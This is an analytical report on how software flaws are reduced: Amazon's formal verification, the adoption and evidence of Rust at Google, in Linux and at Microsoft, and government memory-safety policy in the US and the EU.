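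The other way is to test the code itself much more thoroughly. In property-based testing, engineers state a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates large numbers of random inputs to look for one that violates it. For ShardStore, the software that stores S3's data on disks, engineers wrote a much simpler model of how it should behave. The tool applies the same random operations to ShardStore and the model, simulates hardware failures and compares the results. When the results differ, it cuts the sequence of operations down to a short one that still fails, to help engineers find the cause.

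Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* reports that these methods found 16 bugs in ShardStore. The specifications added about 14% to the code, whereas other formal approaches typically multiply it by two to ten. Engineers could write the specifications in Rust, the same language as ShardStore. According to *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), people without a background in formal methods wrote 20% of the model code, and a third of the engineers had added models or checks of their own. These methods provide less certainty than an exhaustive check of the design, because random tests can miss a bug that such a check would find.

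Other lightweight methods also spread. Some teams run a whole distributed system inside a simulator that controls the timing and order of every message, so they can replay a failure exactly. Before its 2024 Prime Day sale, Amazon ran 733 experiments in which it deliberately injected faults into its shopping site.

These methods don't deal well with overload. A brief slowdown can make customers' programs repeat their requests, which slows the system further even though every part is working as designed. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no practical way to predict such behaviour from a specification. The 2025 outage had a phase like this. After DynamoDB recovered, the system that manages Amazon's servers had so many connections to renew that they expired before it could finish, and engineers needed three hours to restore it. Amazon now uses simulations to study these collapses, but Brooker and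 Desai say the tools are at an early stage.

### Where Amazon pays for proof

For a few components, Amazon uses mathematical proof in addition to model checking and testing. Brooker and Desai say this significant investment can be worthwhile at critical security boundaries, such as the code that controls permissions and the code that isolates customers sharing a machine. Even millions of test cases are weak protection against an attacker, who can search for an input the tests missed, rather than wait for it to occur by chance, and then use it repeatedly.

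Cedar, which Amazon introduced in 2023, is a language for writing permissions, such as a rule that only the payroll team may open salary files. Its developers wrote two versions of the program that applies these rules. One is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and the developers proved that it has various security properties. The other, which customers use, is in Rust. The developers give both versions the same requests and check that the answers match. The proof covers only the Dafny version, so the evidence for the Rust version comes partly from this testing.

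Firecracker runs virtual machines, which let many customers share one physical computer as if each had its own. It imitates in software the network card and disk that each virtual machine needs. These imitated devices are the most complex point of contact between the customer's code, which Amazon cannot trust, and the physical computer. The team used Kani, a tool that analyses Rust code directly, to prove that key properties hold whatever the customer's virtual machine does.

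Amazon has since formally verified a larger component, a module that separates virtual machines on computers with its Graviton5 processor. Mulligan announced the module in *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025). *Isabelle/HOL* reports that the proof is a quarter of a million lines long, including the descriptions of the processor and the code, and that an ordinary laptop can check it in half an hour. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (June 2026) reported that the computers were on general sale and described the module as the first formally verified isolation of its kind in a production cloud. Amazon advertises the proof alongside the chip's speed and memory, so the proof may also attract customers who care about security.

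Proof took too much skilled work to be used more widely. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, told Computer Weekly (*AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*) that until AI began to help, proving a complex protocol could take an order of magnitude more effort than writing it. Cook recalls having about five people who could operate the provers.

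### Success stories, and the barriers that remain

Nearly all these figures come from Amazon's own staff. Some were justifying their own projects, and a cloud company benefits from looking careful. The staff published no list of failed or abandoned projects, and Cook does not name the ones that languished. No team built the same system without formal methods for comparison. Newcombe and colleagues made an informed judgement that no other technique they knew of could have found these bugs, but nobody tested it.

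Other companies report similar results. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* collects accounts from Microsoft, MongoDB and others, and says that Oracle has written hundreds of TLA+ specifications for dozens of cloud services. These are also success stories, and Lamport warns that companies seldom discuss how they work. One account comes close to a real test: in March 2018 David Turner modelled part of Elasticsearch, a search program, and found a bug that no user had reported. The developers fixed it in the next version. A few months later, a user of an older version reported a strange failure whose cause exactly matched the bug in the model.

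Brooker and Desai acknowledge that adoption is still far from complete after 15 years. The tools remain hard to learn, many lack a convenient interface, and even leading universities rarely teach the basics of formal reasoning. Experienced engineers often arrive at Amazon unfamiliar with even the simpler methods, such as replaying failures in a simulator.

Cook says the main difficulty is describing exactly what a system should do and deciding what to assume, such as that the compiler or processor is correct. He estimates that perhaps 3,000 people in the world specialise in this kind of reasoning, and says the logicians among them tend to have different interests from the engineers Amazon usually hires, so Amazon also needs managers who understand both groups. He says AI is making the technical part of the work dramatically easier.

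## Adding safe code piece by piece: Rust

Amazon wrote ShardStore, Firecracker and the version of Cedar that customers use in Rust. Rust's compiler doesn't check whether a program does what it is meant to do, so Rust guarantees much less than a full proof does. But a team can use Rust without writing a specification, and can add it to an existing product one component at a time.

### Java for applications, C for everything underneath

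Java, which Sun Microsystems released in 1995, made memory safety normal for business software. Sun promoted it mainly as a way to write a program once and run it on any kind of computer, so many programmers got memory safety along with something they wanted more.

This safety depended on a garbage collector, which uses processor time, needs spare memory and can pause a program while it works. Hertz and Berger found in 2005 that programs with a good collector ran as fast as those with manual memory management when given five times the memory they strictly needed. With three times the memory they ran 17% slower, and with twice the memory about 70% slower. A bank could buy more memory for its servers, but the makers of operating systems and browsers mostly stayed with C and C++. In *Memory Safety is a Red Herring*, Klabnik writes that programmers came to take it for granted that "managed" languages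 were safe and that people used "unmanaged" languages to build them.

In the early 2000s, researchers at AT&T and Cornell University developed Cyclone, a dialect of C intended to be safe. It checked array bounds and grouped memory into regions, so that the compiler could reject a pointer that might outlive the memory it pointed to. Cyclone looked like C, but programmers still had to alter their old code and add annotations. It had few libraries and no large company committed to maintaining it, so adopters gained little apart from safety in return for this work. The researchers eventually ended the project, noting that Rust uses several of their ideas.

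### Ownership and borrowing

Graydon Hoare began Rust in 2006 as a personal project while working at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and Mozilla later paid a team to develop it. Rust's central idea is that every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value's memory. If one function passes ownership of a value to another, the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable, so the program cannot free the same memory twice.

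Code can also borrow a value, which means using it for a while through a reference. At any moment a value may have many references that only read it, or a single one that can change it, but never both. This program breaks the rule:

```rust
let mut readings = vec![18, 21, 19];
let first = &readings[0];
readings.push(22);
println!("{first}");
```

The equivalent program in C++ compiles, and this can happen when it runs:

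1. The list has room for three readings, and "first" holds the address of the first one.
2. The third line adds a fourth reading. There is no room, so the program reserves a larger block of memory, copies the readings there and frees the old block.
3. "first" still holds the old address, so the last line reads memory that the program has already given back.

Rust's compiler rejects the program because "first" borrows the list until the last line, and the third line changes the list before then. If the programmer prints the reading before adding the new one, the compiler accepts the program.

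A loop that changes the list it is going through breaks the same rule. According to Klabnik, the result of such a loop is undefined in C++, while Java sometimes stops with an error and Ruby can silently skip items. The rule also prevents two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) from changing the same data without coordinating.

The compiler checks the ownership rules before the program runs, so they add almost nothing to the running time. It also works out where to free each piece of memory, much as a careful C programmer would by hand. Bounds checks remain in the finished program, but they usually slow it only slightly.

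Programmers give up some flexibility when they use Rust. The compiler rejects some correct programs because it cannot verify that they are correct. For example, a list in which each item points to both of its neighbours is routine to write in C but awkward in Rust.

### What "unsafe" permits

An operating system has to write to hardware at particular addresses and call functions in C, and Rust's compiler cannot check either. Rust allows these operations only in code marked "unsafe". Unsafe code can follow a raw memory address, call a function whose safety the compiler cannot confirm, and do a few other risky things. The borrowing rules and the bounds checks on ordinary arrays still apply there, although Vander Stoep says many people believe they don't.

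Rust programmers usually hide unsafe code behind functions that the rest of the program cannot misuse. Rust's own list type, for example, manages raw memory internally, but programs need no unsafe code to use it. Klabnik points out that when a memory error occurs, engineers know to start looking in the unsafe code, whereas in a C program the fault could be anywhere.

### Why old code can stay

Rewriting old code is the most expensive way to adopt Rust, at perhaps $1,000 a line. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, Google engineers Vander Stoep and Rebert (2024) argue that a company should write new code in a safe language and leave most of the old code alone.

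The case for adding safe code piece by piece depends on how long flaws survive. People keep finding and fixing flaws in code that is in use, so code that is otherwise unchanged contains fewer of them each year. If the average flaw lasts λ years, the fraction that survives for t years is e^(−t/λ). Google saw lifetimes of about 2.5 years in Android and Chromium, which means new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. An outside study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which reduce the ratio to 3.4.

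Suppose a company adds the same amount of C++ every year, and each year's code contains 100 memory flaws. If flaws stay hidden for an average of 2.5 years, the company ends up with a steady 250 hidden flaws, finding 100 and adding 100 each year. It then starts writing new code in Rust, which we assume for simplicity has no memory flaws, and leaves the existing C++ alone.

| Years after the change | Hidden flaws if all new code is in Rust | Hidden flaws if half of it is |
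|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 2.5 | 92 | 171 |
| 5 | 34 | 142 |
| 10 | 5 | 127 |

Rewriting the old code would achieve much less. If the company has been writing C++ for 20 years, three-quarters of its code is more than five years old, but that code contains only about 14% of the hidden flaws. Rewriting all of it would remove 34 flaws, whereas five years of writing only Rust removes 216. With the longer lifetimes from the outside study, the old code contains about 29% of the flaws, so the argument is weaker but still holds.

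A sudden change of language is unrealistic, so Google simulated a gradual one. In its simulation, the codebase doubles every six years and the move to safe languages takes ten years. By the end, memory flaws have fallen sharply even though the amount of unsafe code has grown.

The argument is limited because the lifetimes come only from flaws that somebody eventually found. Old code may contain many others, and a better search method could expose them all at once. Old code also gets safer only as long as somebody keeps repairing it. Google itself makes exceptions for old code that attackers can easily reach. For example, Chromium's engineers replaced the parts of the browser that read PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format, because these handle data from any website.

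Leaving old code in place works only if the new code can call it. Rust can call C functions directly, so it avoided the long wait for interfaces that held Ada back. Calling C++ code is harder. The Rust Foundation's *Rust/C++ Interop Initiative* (2026) reports that Google gave the foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, $1 million to improve how Rust works with C++, and that the foundation was still working on this in September 2026.

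Other projects have adopted a similar policy. Rudra (2026) reports in *Systemd Wants Rust in, But its Core Will Have to Wait* that the developers of systemd, which starts and manages the background programs on most Linux computers, now accept programs in Rust but are not converting their existing C code.

### Fewer memory flaws on Android

Android is the largest public test of this approach. The number of memory errors among its vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to a news report that Vulners reposted. Google had found 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the whole year. Memory errors also fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, but the share is weaker evidence than the count because it can fall when other flaws become more common.

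If the counts and the shares cover the same flaws, Android's total fell from roughly 290 to 150, while flaws of other kinds rose from about 70 to 114. Rust does not prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, made the same point in December 2026 (Campos Ortiz, 2026, *Linus Torvalds, creador de Linux, advierte sobre los límites de Rust*).

Rust also cannot account for the whole decline in memory flaws. The Android team began moving new work to safe languages around 2019, but it wrote very little Rust before 2023, and Google was already reporting the decline in 2022. The early gains must have come largely from other sources, perhaps Java and Kotlin, the safe languages that Android also uses, and work to make the C++ code safer. Vander Stoep and Rebert acknowledge that this other work may explain why the results were better than their simulation predicted.

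### One near-miss in five million lines

By November 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in them. Unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images, could write past the end of a block of memory. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, the component that hands out memory to programs, had surrounded the block with areas that programs could not access, so the bad write caused a crash instead of silently corrupting data. The crash reports did not make clear what had happened, which delayed the repair.

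One flaw in 5 million lines is 0.2 flaws per million lines. Google's historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, so Vander Stoep claims a more than thousandfold reduction.

A ratio based on a count of one is very uncertain. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is an expected count of about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, which would still be about 900 times lower than the rate in C and C++. Much of the Rust code is also too new for its flaws to have surfaced. If flaws go unnoticed for 2.5 years on average, people have found only about a third of those in year-old code. Adjusting for both problems still leaves Rust's rate about 300 times lower.

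Differences in the kind of code are harder to correct for. The C and C++ figure comes from years of older code, and Google doesn't explain how it was calculated. New components may also have cleaner designs, whatever their language. These differences could easily account for a factor of two or five, but probably not for a factor of several hundred. So the exact ratio is uncertain, but the reduction is almost certainly very large.

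In the same data, even unsafe Rust has far fewer known flaws per line than C and C++, which answers the common objection that it might be as dangerous as C. About 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the flaw rate of C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 flaws. Even if two-thirds were still hidden, Google should have found more than 60, but it found one. Vander Stoep suggests this is because reviewers examine unsafe blocks more closely and the blocks are small enough to reason about separately.

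A month after Google published these figures, Linux received its first CVE for Rust code. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Rust Code Sees Its First CVE Vulnerability* describes a race condition in unsafe code in the Rust version of Binder, which Android programs use to exchange messages. The race could corrupt memory and crash the system. Binder is part of the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it may fall outside Google's 5 million lines. Counting it would double the rate to 0.4 per million lines.

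Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2025), noted that the kernel's C code had received 159 CVEs the same day. That comparison is not very informative because Linux contains far more C than Rust.

### Faster changes, and how fair the comparison is

Google adopted Rust for security, and Vander Stoep says the biggest surprise was its effect on development speed. When a change causes trouble, engineers roll it back, or withdraw it. They rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes. A year earlier, Vander Stoep and Rebert had put the overall rollback rate for Rust at less than half that for C++. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent 25% less time in review. Rollbacks probably matter most, because one bad change can block other teams and force them to rebuild and retest their work.

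Google made the comparison fairer by matching changes of similar size and including only those by its own Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages. Rust needs slightly fewer lines to do the same work, so matching by size favours C++, if anything.

But nobody assigned the work to languages at random. Teams tend to use Rust for new components, while much of the C++ work is on old ones. Changing 200 lines of ten-year-old code that dozens of other programs rely on is riskier than changing 200 lines of last year's code, whatever the language. Google matched the changes by size but not by the age of the surrounding code, so age may explain some of the gap. Zeigler's comparison of C and Ada at Verdix had the same weakness. A fairer test would compare Rust and C++ components of the same age, and Google could probably do that with records it already has.

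The enthusiasm of early users is a less convincing explanation, because Rust's rollback rate kept falling as Rust grew from a small part of new Android code to about half. If its advantage had come only from unusually keen early users, it should have shrunk as more programmers joined.

Google's charts also show the rollback rates without units. Readers cannot tell whether "four times" means 8% against 2%, which would greatly change a team's working week, or 0.4% against 0.1%, which few engineers would notice.

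These gains count towards B because Google keeps all the time it saves on reviews and rollbacks. Even if a fairer comparison showed that Rust was no faster than C++, Google would get the extra security at almost no continuing cost, and the only obstacle would be the cost of switching.

### Learning Rust

For most teams, much of that switching cost is training. Google surveyed more than 1,000 of its developers who had written Rust in 2022. Over two-thirds felt confident contributing to Rust code within two months, but only a third felt as productive as in their other languages by then. Just over half did within four months. An engineer who works at half speed for three months costs an employer six weeks of pay, which is much easier to recover over years of writing Rust than on one short project.

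Google's developers also had colleagues they could ask for help, and their company had decided to use Rust. Fulton, Chan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 professional developers at various organisations and surveyed 178 members of the Rust community. People in both groups complained of a steep learning curve and missing libraries, and worried about finding Rust programmers to hire. Nearly all of them had persisted with Rust, so the study probably understates the difficulty for people who gave up.

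### The dispute in Linux

Google's managers can decide that a team will use Rust, but Linux has hundreds of maintainers, each responsible for part of the code. Many work for different companies. The project accepted Rust in 2022 as an experiment it could reverse.

In January 2025, Abdiel Janulgue submitted a small module that would let Rust drivers use direct memory access (DMA), through which devices move data to and from memory without occupying the processor. Almost every device uses DMA, and Corbet (2025) wrote in *Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping* that no interesting driver in Rust was possible without it. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the C code for DMA, replied "No rust code in kernel/dma, please", although the module was in a different directory. The Rust developers offered to maintain the module themselves. Hellwig still refused, arguing that any second language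 would make Linux "impossible to maintain".

The worry was reasonable. Kernel developers often change functions that other parts of the kernel call, and whoever makes the change normally repairs every caller. If some callers are in Rust, a C programmer has to learn Rust or wait for somebody who knows it. Another developer pointed out that a Rust build problem had already delayed one set of changes. Kroah-Hartman attributed that delay to people missing a tool problem over the holidays. But Hellwig's alternative, a separate copy of the module's code in every driver, would have required more repairs after each change.

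In *Re: Rust kernel policy* (February 2025), Torvalds settled the matter by telling Hellwig that nobody had to read or write Rust, but that maintainers who ignored it had no say over it and could not decide who used their code. Hellwig then gave up two of six maintainer posts, including the one for DMA, according to Leemhuis in *Rust DMA dispute in the Linux kernel*. heise online's *The Rust DMA dispute in the Linux kernel* reports that Karol Herbst, who helped maintain a graphics driver, also resigned after another senior developer, during the argument, used a phrase that Herbst associated with the far right. An estimate of switching costs in dollars per line would leave out the loss of experienced maintainers.

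In December 2025 the leading maintainers agreed that the experiment had succeeded. *Leading items* (2025), an edition of the Linux news site LWN, reports that Rust code in the kernel had grown fivefold in a year and that millions of Android devices were running some of it. Kroah-Hartman said that drivers in Rust were proving far safer than those in C. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, said its maintainers were "about a year away" from refusing new drivers in C. That would be a mandate, but it would come from the people who review the drivers, and old drivers could stay as they were.

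Rust is still a small part of Linux. In *Rust for Linux*, Ojeda (2025) counts about 2,500 sets of changes from some 300 people over the life of the project, while 1,918 developers contributed more than 13,000 individual changes to Linux as a whole in one nine-week cycle in 2024. Some of the accepted Rust code does very little. Tyr, a driver for Arm's graphics chips, entered the kernel in late 2025. In *not capable of much*, a reader who posts as TheJH (2026) found that it could turn the chip on, reset it and read some basic information. A Tyr developer replied that the driver could not start the chip's own software until several other Rust modules were accepted into Linux.

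In *rust: conclude the Rust experiment*, the patch that made the decision official, Ojeda (2025) warned of "a ton of work" still to do and hoped companies would now give their kernel developers time to learn Rust. In 2026 the Rust Project's *Rust for Linux* still listed as a goal that Linux should build on every type of processor it supports using only Rust's stable features. According to the Rust Foundation's *Rust Program Manager Updates* (2026), the list of language improvements for Linux grew from one to thirteen in two years. The foundation presents this as progress, and most of the items are under way, but the longer list also indicates how much the kernel still needs from the language.

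### Microsoft and the wider industry

Microsoft had tried to replace Windows with a safe system and failed, so it began to replace parts of Windows instead. In 2022 Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, publicly urged programmers not to start new projects in C or C++ and to use Rust wherever a garbage collector was unacceptable. By 2023 the company had about 150,000 lines of Rust in a library that displays text and about 36,000 in the part of the Windows kernel that draws graphics. Microsoft reported that the new text code ran somewhat faster than the old.

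In 2025 researchers at the security firm Check Point found that a malformed image could make the Rust graphics code attempt to access memory past the end of an array. Rust's bounds check caught the error and stopped the program, but the program was the kernel, so the whole computer crashed. An attacker could use the bug to crash the computer but not to take it over. Rust does not prevent such shutdowns, which may be nearly as bad as a break-in when the computer runs a hospital monitor or a car.

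AMD, which makes processors and graphics chips, began assembling a small Rust team in 2026. *AMD создаёт команду для внедрения Rust в GPU-стек* (2026), a Russian news report, quotes a job advertisement in which AMD calls Rust a "core technical direction" for the software that runs its graphics chips. The advertisement shows what AMD intends, but it is weak evidence of how much Rust the company will eventually use.

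Surveys of programmers are the closest available measure of Rust's use across the industry. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 15% of respondents had worked in Rust during the past year, compared with 24% for C++, 22% for C and 29% for Java. That is a large share for a language whose first stable version was ten years old, but it includes anyone who used Rust seriously, even as a hobby. The figure doesn't measure how much of an employer's code is in Rust, which is probably very little for most firms with old C or C++ products.

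### Whether safety won programmers over

In the same survey, 72% of those who had used Rust wanted to keep using it, a higher share than for any other language. Safety alone is unlikely to explain this, since programmers in Meyerovich and Rabkin's survey gave safety only modest weight.

Rust's tools may better explain why programmers adopted it. A standard program called Cargo builds a project, runs its tests and downloads any libraries it needs from a public collection. A C++ team has to choose among several build systems, and adding one library can take an afternoon. Rust's compiler also gives unusually clear error messages and often suggests a correction. Participants in the study by Fulton and colleagues praised the tools and documentation, though they valued safety too. Ada's poor early tools drove many organisations away.

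Kroah-Hartman's own conversion fits this explanation. In a talk quoted in Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* (2026), he recalled being happy with C until a friend recommended Rust because "It makes programming fun again."

Klabnik gives safety more credit, and thinks that advertising memory safety got Rust where it is. In this view, Rust appeals to programmers because it combines the protection of a managed language with the low overhead of C. Companies had their own reasons. Google chose Rust for security and found out afterwards that reviews were faster, whereas someone learning a language at home is more likely to care about good tools. People who learned Rust at home probably made it easier for companies to choose it, because they wrote libraries and companies could hire them.

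Safety may also be part of why programmers enjoy Rust. A beginner's mistake in kernel C can corrupt memory and take days to trace, while the Rust compiler catches many such mistakes in seconds. The Rust Project says the language has brought in contributors who would never have felt confident writing low-level code in C.

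## Government pressure for memory-safe code

Google moved Android to memory-safe languages, and Linux's maintainers accepted Rust, without any government telling them to. From 2022 the US government urged other software makers to follow, but nearly everything it published was advice. Its main purchasing rule on secure development did not concern the choice of language, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2026. The European Union has passed a law with large fines, but it too lets manufacturers choose their languages.

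### Why the market may supply too little safety

The economic case for government action starts from the fact that the company choosing a programming language bears only part of the harm from a bad choice. *Investing in Rust* (Miller, 2024) illustrates this with a February 2024 cyberattack on a UnitedHealth company, which hurt the finances of 94% of US hospitals. Nearly 60% reported losing more than $1 million a day. The attack shows how damage can fall on customers, but it is a poor example of a memory-safety failure because the attackers got in with stolen login details, as UnitedHealth's chief executive had told Congress that May.

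Buyers could correct this by paying more for safe products, but they usually can't tell which products are safe. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two routers, one with software written in Rust and the other in C. The hospital can't inspect either program, and both salespeople call their router secure. If the Rust router costs more, its maker has no easy way to prove that it is worth more, so the hospital sensibly buys the cheaper one. Watson and colleagues add that vendors, too, often can't work out how much extra protection a stronger, more expensive method would give. They compare today's security add-ons to the kits that drivers bought to fix badly designed cars before governments regulated car safety.

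Old code also holds firms back. C and C++ had a head start of decades, so most low-level libraries, tools and trained staff suit them. In October 2022 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, brought together about 25 officials, engineers and researchers to discuss memory safety. They described a vicious circle in which students learn C because they expect employers to want it, so employers who want Rust programmers find few to hire. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, points to the upfront cost of training people and connecting new code to old applications. Miller says preventive inventions of all kinds tend to spread slowly.

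The right remedy depends on which of these problems matters most. Liability would help if firms neglect safety because other people bear the damage. Standards would help if buyers and vendors lack information, and subsidies or better tools would help if switching is too expensive.

Miller also argues that Rust saves firms money. If she is right, many firms are ignoring their own interests as well as their customers'. In her example, 60 of a company's 100 engineers maintain and operate existing software. If memory safety halved that work, 30 of them could move to new products. Miller calls the halving a conservative assumption. Her best evidence for it is that Amazon's Prime Video team saw its Rust software crash a tenth as often as its C++ software, though the same engineers ran both. But maintenance also includes adding features and adapting to other systems, and there is little reason to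 expect Rust to halve that work.

### A common standard or public money

Watson and colleagues want a standard definition of memory safety before governments require it, because two bidders for a defence contract that asks for "strong memory safety" today may understand the term differently. Their proposed definition would have several levels of assurance and would not name a product. A bidder might meet it with Rust, or with CHERI, a processor design that tracks which memory each pointer may use and stops a C program that tries to use memory outside those limits. Governments could then, for example, require strong memory safety in all wireless access points shipped after 2034. Insurers and courts could use the same definition.

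Watson and several co-authors developed CHERI, which a rule requiring a safe language would exclude, so they have an interest in a neutral standard. But the argument doesn't depend on CHERI. The Pentagon's list of approved languages aged badly, and a list with Rust at the top might too.

Watson and colleagues also warn against moving too fast. If a government orders firms to use technology that is not ready, the failure could discredit memory safety in general. A requirement is reasonable only when safe products are widely available, but vendors have little reason to supply them widely until they expect a requirement. Watson and colleagues would announce rules many years ahead and tighten them gradually. In their timeline, nearly all new security-critical systems become memory-safe by 2037, and nearly all other new systems by 2047. These dates are their judgement of what is realistic, and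 a major attack or a research advance could change them.

Miller proposes a 5% federal tax on cloud computing, modelled on the fuel tax that pays for American highways. The tax would have raised $13.5 billion in 2023 from the biggest American providers, which had revenue of $270 billion that year. The money would go to security agencies and to a trust for open-source software, which most commercial products contain. The government would also check open-source libraries and help govern new security technologies such as Rust. Miller was the founding chair of the Rust Foundation's board and led Rust work at Amazon, so she knows the obstacles well but is not a neutral judge of how much support Rust deserves.

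At the industry estimate of $1,000 a line, even $13.5 billion of government money would pay to rewrite only 13.5 million of the billions of lines in use. Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* proposes that the government spend $100 million to convert 100 million lines of open-source code to Rust before 2030. That is $1 a line, so the plan depends on AI making translation about a thousand times cheaper.

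### What US agencies asked for

In November 2022 the National Security Agency (NSA) recommended that organisations use memory-safe languages "when possible". In December 2023 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries urged software makers to publish "memory safe roadmaps", which are plans for eliminating memory errors from their products. A year earlier, people at the Consumer Reports meeting had suggested that the government could demand a similar plan from companies before buying their software. The agencies adopted the idea without that condition. The White House added its support in a February 2024 report, *Back to the Building Blocks*, which also imposed no requirements.

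The advice became more specific in October 2024, when CISA and the FBI published *Product Security Bad Practices*. The revised version (2025) calls it dangerous to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a memory-safe language is readily available. It also asks makers of existing products to publish a memory-safety roadmap by the end of 2025.

A company could have met the request on the last day of 2025 without having changed any code, as long as it published a credible plan and then made a reasonable effort to follow it. Products whose support was due to end before 2030 did not need a plan. CISA described the guidance as voluntary, and it "imposes no requirement" to avoid the practices it lists. Some news headlines wrongly presented the request as a deadline for dropping C and C++ by 2026.

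No public count of the roadmaps appears to exist, so it is unclear how many firms have published one or how many are following theirs. By contrast, the Pentagon did count Ada waivers, though it interpreted them badly.

The government kept giving this advice after the change of president. In June 2025, CISA's *New Guidance Released Reducing Memory Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) announced another guide with the NSA, about the obstacles to adopting safe languages and ways around them. A purchasing rule from September 2022, memo M-22-18, was still in force at that time. The table lists the main American documents, none of which is a law.

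| Date | Document | Kind | Does it concern the choice of language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | M-22-18 | Purchasing rule | No |
| November 2022 | NSA guidance | Advice | Yes |
| December 2023 | Roadmap guide | Advice | Yes |
| February 2024 | White House report | Advice | Yes |
| October 2024, revised January 2025 | *Product Security Bad Practices* | Advice | Yes |
| June 2025 | CISA and NSA guide | Advice | Yes |
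| January 2026 | M-26-05 | Withdrawal of the purchasing rule | No |

### The form that vendors had to sign

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued M-22-18. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains how it worked:

1. Each agency made an inventory of the software it used. This included operating systems, cloud services and products with software inside them.
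2. The agency asked the producer of each finished product to attest that it followed secure development practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body. From March 2024 all agencies could use the same form.
3. If a producer could not attest, the agency had to ask OMB for more time before it could go on using the product.

The practices concerned how a vendor organised its work, including how it protected the computers it used to build software and how it checked its code for vulnerabilities, so a company that wrote everything in C could sign the form truthfully.

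*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) withdrew the rule on January 23, 2026. Vought, the director of OMB, called the rule "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that it kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and failed to address insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory and assess their risks, and they may continue to use the form.

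Steve Lipner, who had helped create Microsoft's security lifecycle, replied for SAFECode, an industry group. SAFECode had not found the form "especially burdensome", because vendors only had to state that they followed the practices, not prove it in a report. Its main complaint had been that the form covered too few of the recommended practices. It also pointed out that one form was valid for the whole government, whereas a vendor may now have to prepare different documents for each agency. Agencies would need scarce software experts to write their own requirements.

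Vought's word "unproven" seems fair, because there is no published evidence that the signed forms led to fewer flaws. "Burdensome" is harder to judge. SAFECode represents companies with well-established security programmes, which had the least work to do. A small vendor without one would have found the form much harder to sign, though getting such vendors to improve was presumably the purpose. The form did not cover memory safety, so the withdrawal is not evidence about memory-safety rules.

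### Europe's law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding and covers most commercial hardware and software that connects to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Its preamble gives much the same reasons as the market-failure argument: vulnerabilities are widespread, manufacturers are inconsistent about updates, and users lack the information to choose safer products.

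The preamble also says that the requirements should be "technology-neutral". Those reproduced on the site cyberresilienceact.eu include designing a product to limit the ways an attacker can reach it and to reduce the impact of an incident. The manufacturer decides how to do this and may keep using C. But it must also fix security flaws throughout a support period, usually of at least five years, and normally cannot charge for the updates. This seems the part of the Act most likely to affect the choice of language. A maker of cheap cameras that used to stop maintaining a product once it shipped will now have to pay engineers to repair its memory errors for years, so it has more reason to prevent them.

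The penalties are large enough to matter. The text of the Act on the site of the law firm Hannes Snellman sets fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €600 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million.

Only the reporting rules of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply so far. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that they took effect on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the reports go to national response teams and usually also to the EU's cybersecurity agency.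 If these bodies published the causes of the flaws, they could help settle what share of exploited flaws are memory errors. Current estimates range from 20% to 75%.

Most of the other obligations begin on December 11, 2027. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) dates the Commission's guidance on the Act to July 27, 2026, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first supporting standard has also been published. Manufacturers will use such standards to learn what the Act's general wording means in practice. If the standards treat memory safety as normal good practice, a company using C for a new product may have to explain why. If they don't mention it, the Act will affect the choice of language mostly through the cost of updates.

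The Act stops member states from adding their own security requirements for products on sale, but it lets any buyer ask for more. So a ministry or hospital could still insist on memory-safe code, the kind of demand Watson and colleagues want a standard to make possible.

### Who can sue

The EU also revised its product liability rules in 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put them into national law. The new directive treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective program can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect, and claims can also cover damage to private property and the loss of personal data. When technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

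Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive does not mention programming languages. It also does not let businesses claim compensation. If attackers shut down a hospital through a flaw in its software, an injured patient could sue the software's maker under the directive, but the hospital could not use it to recover lost income.

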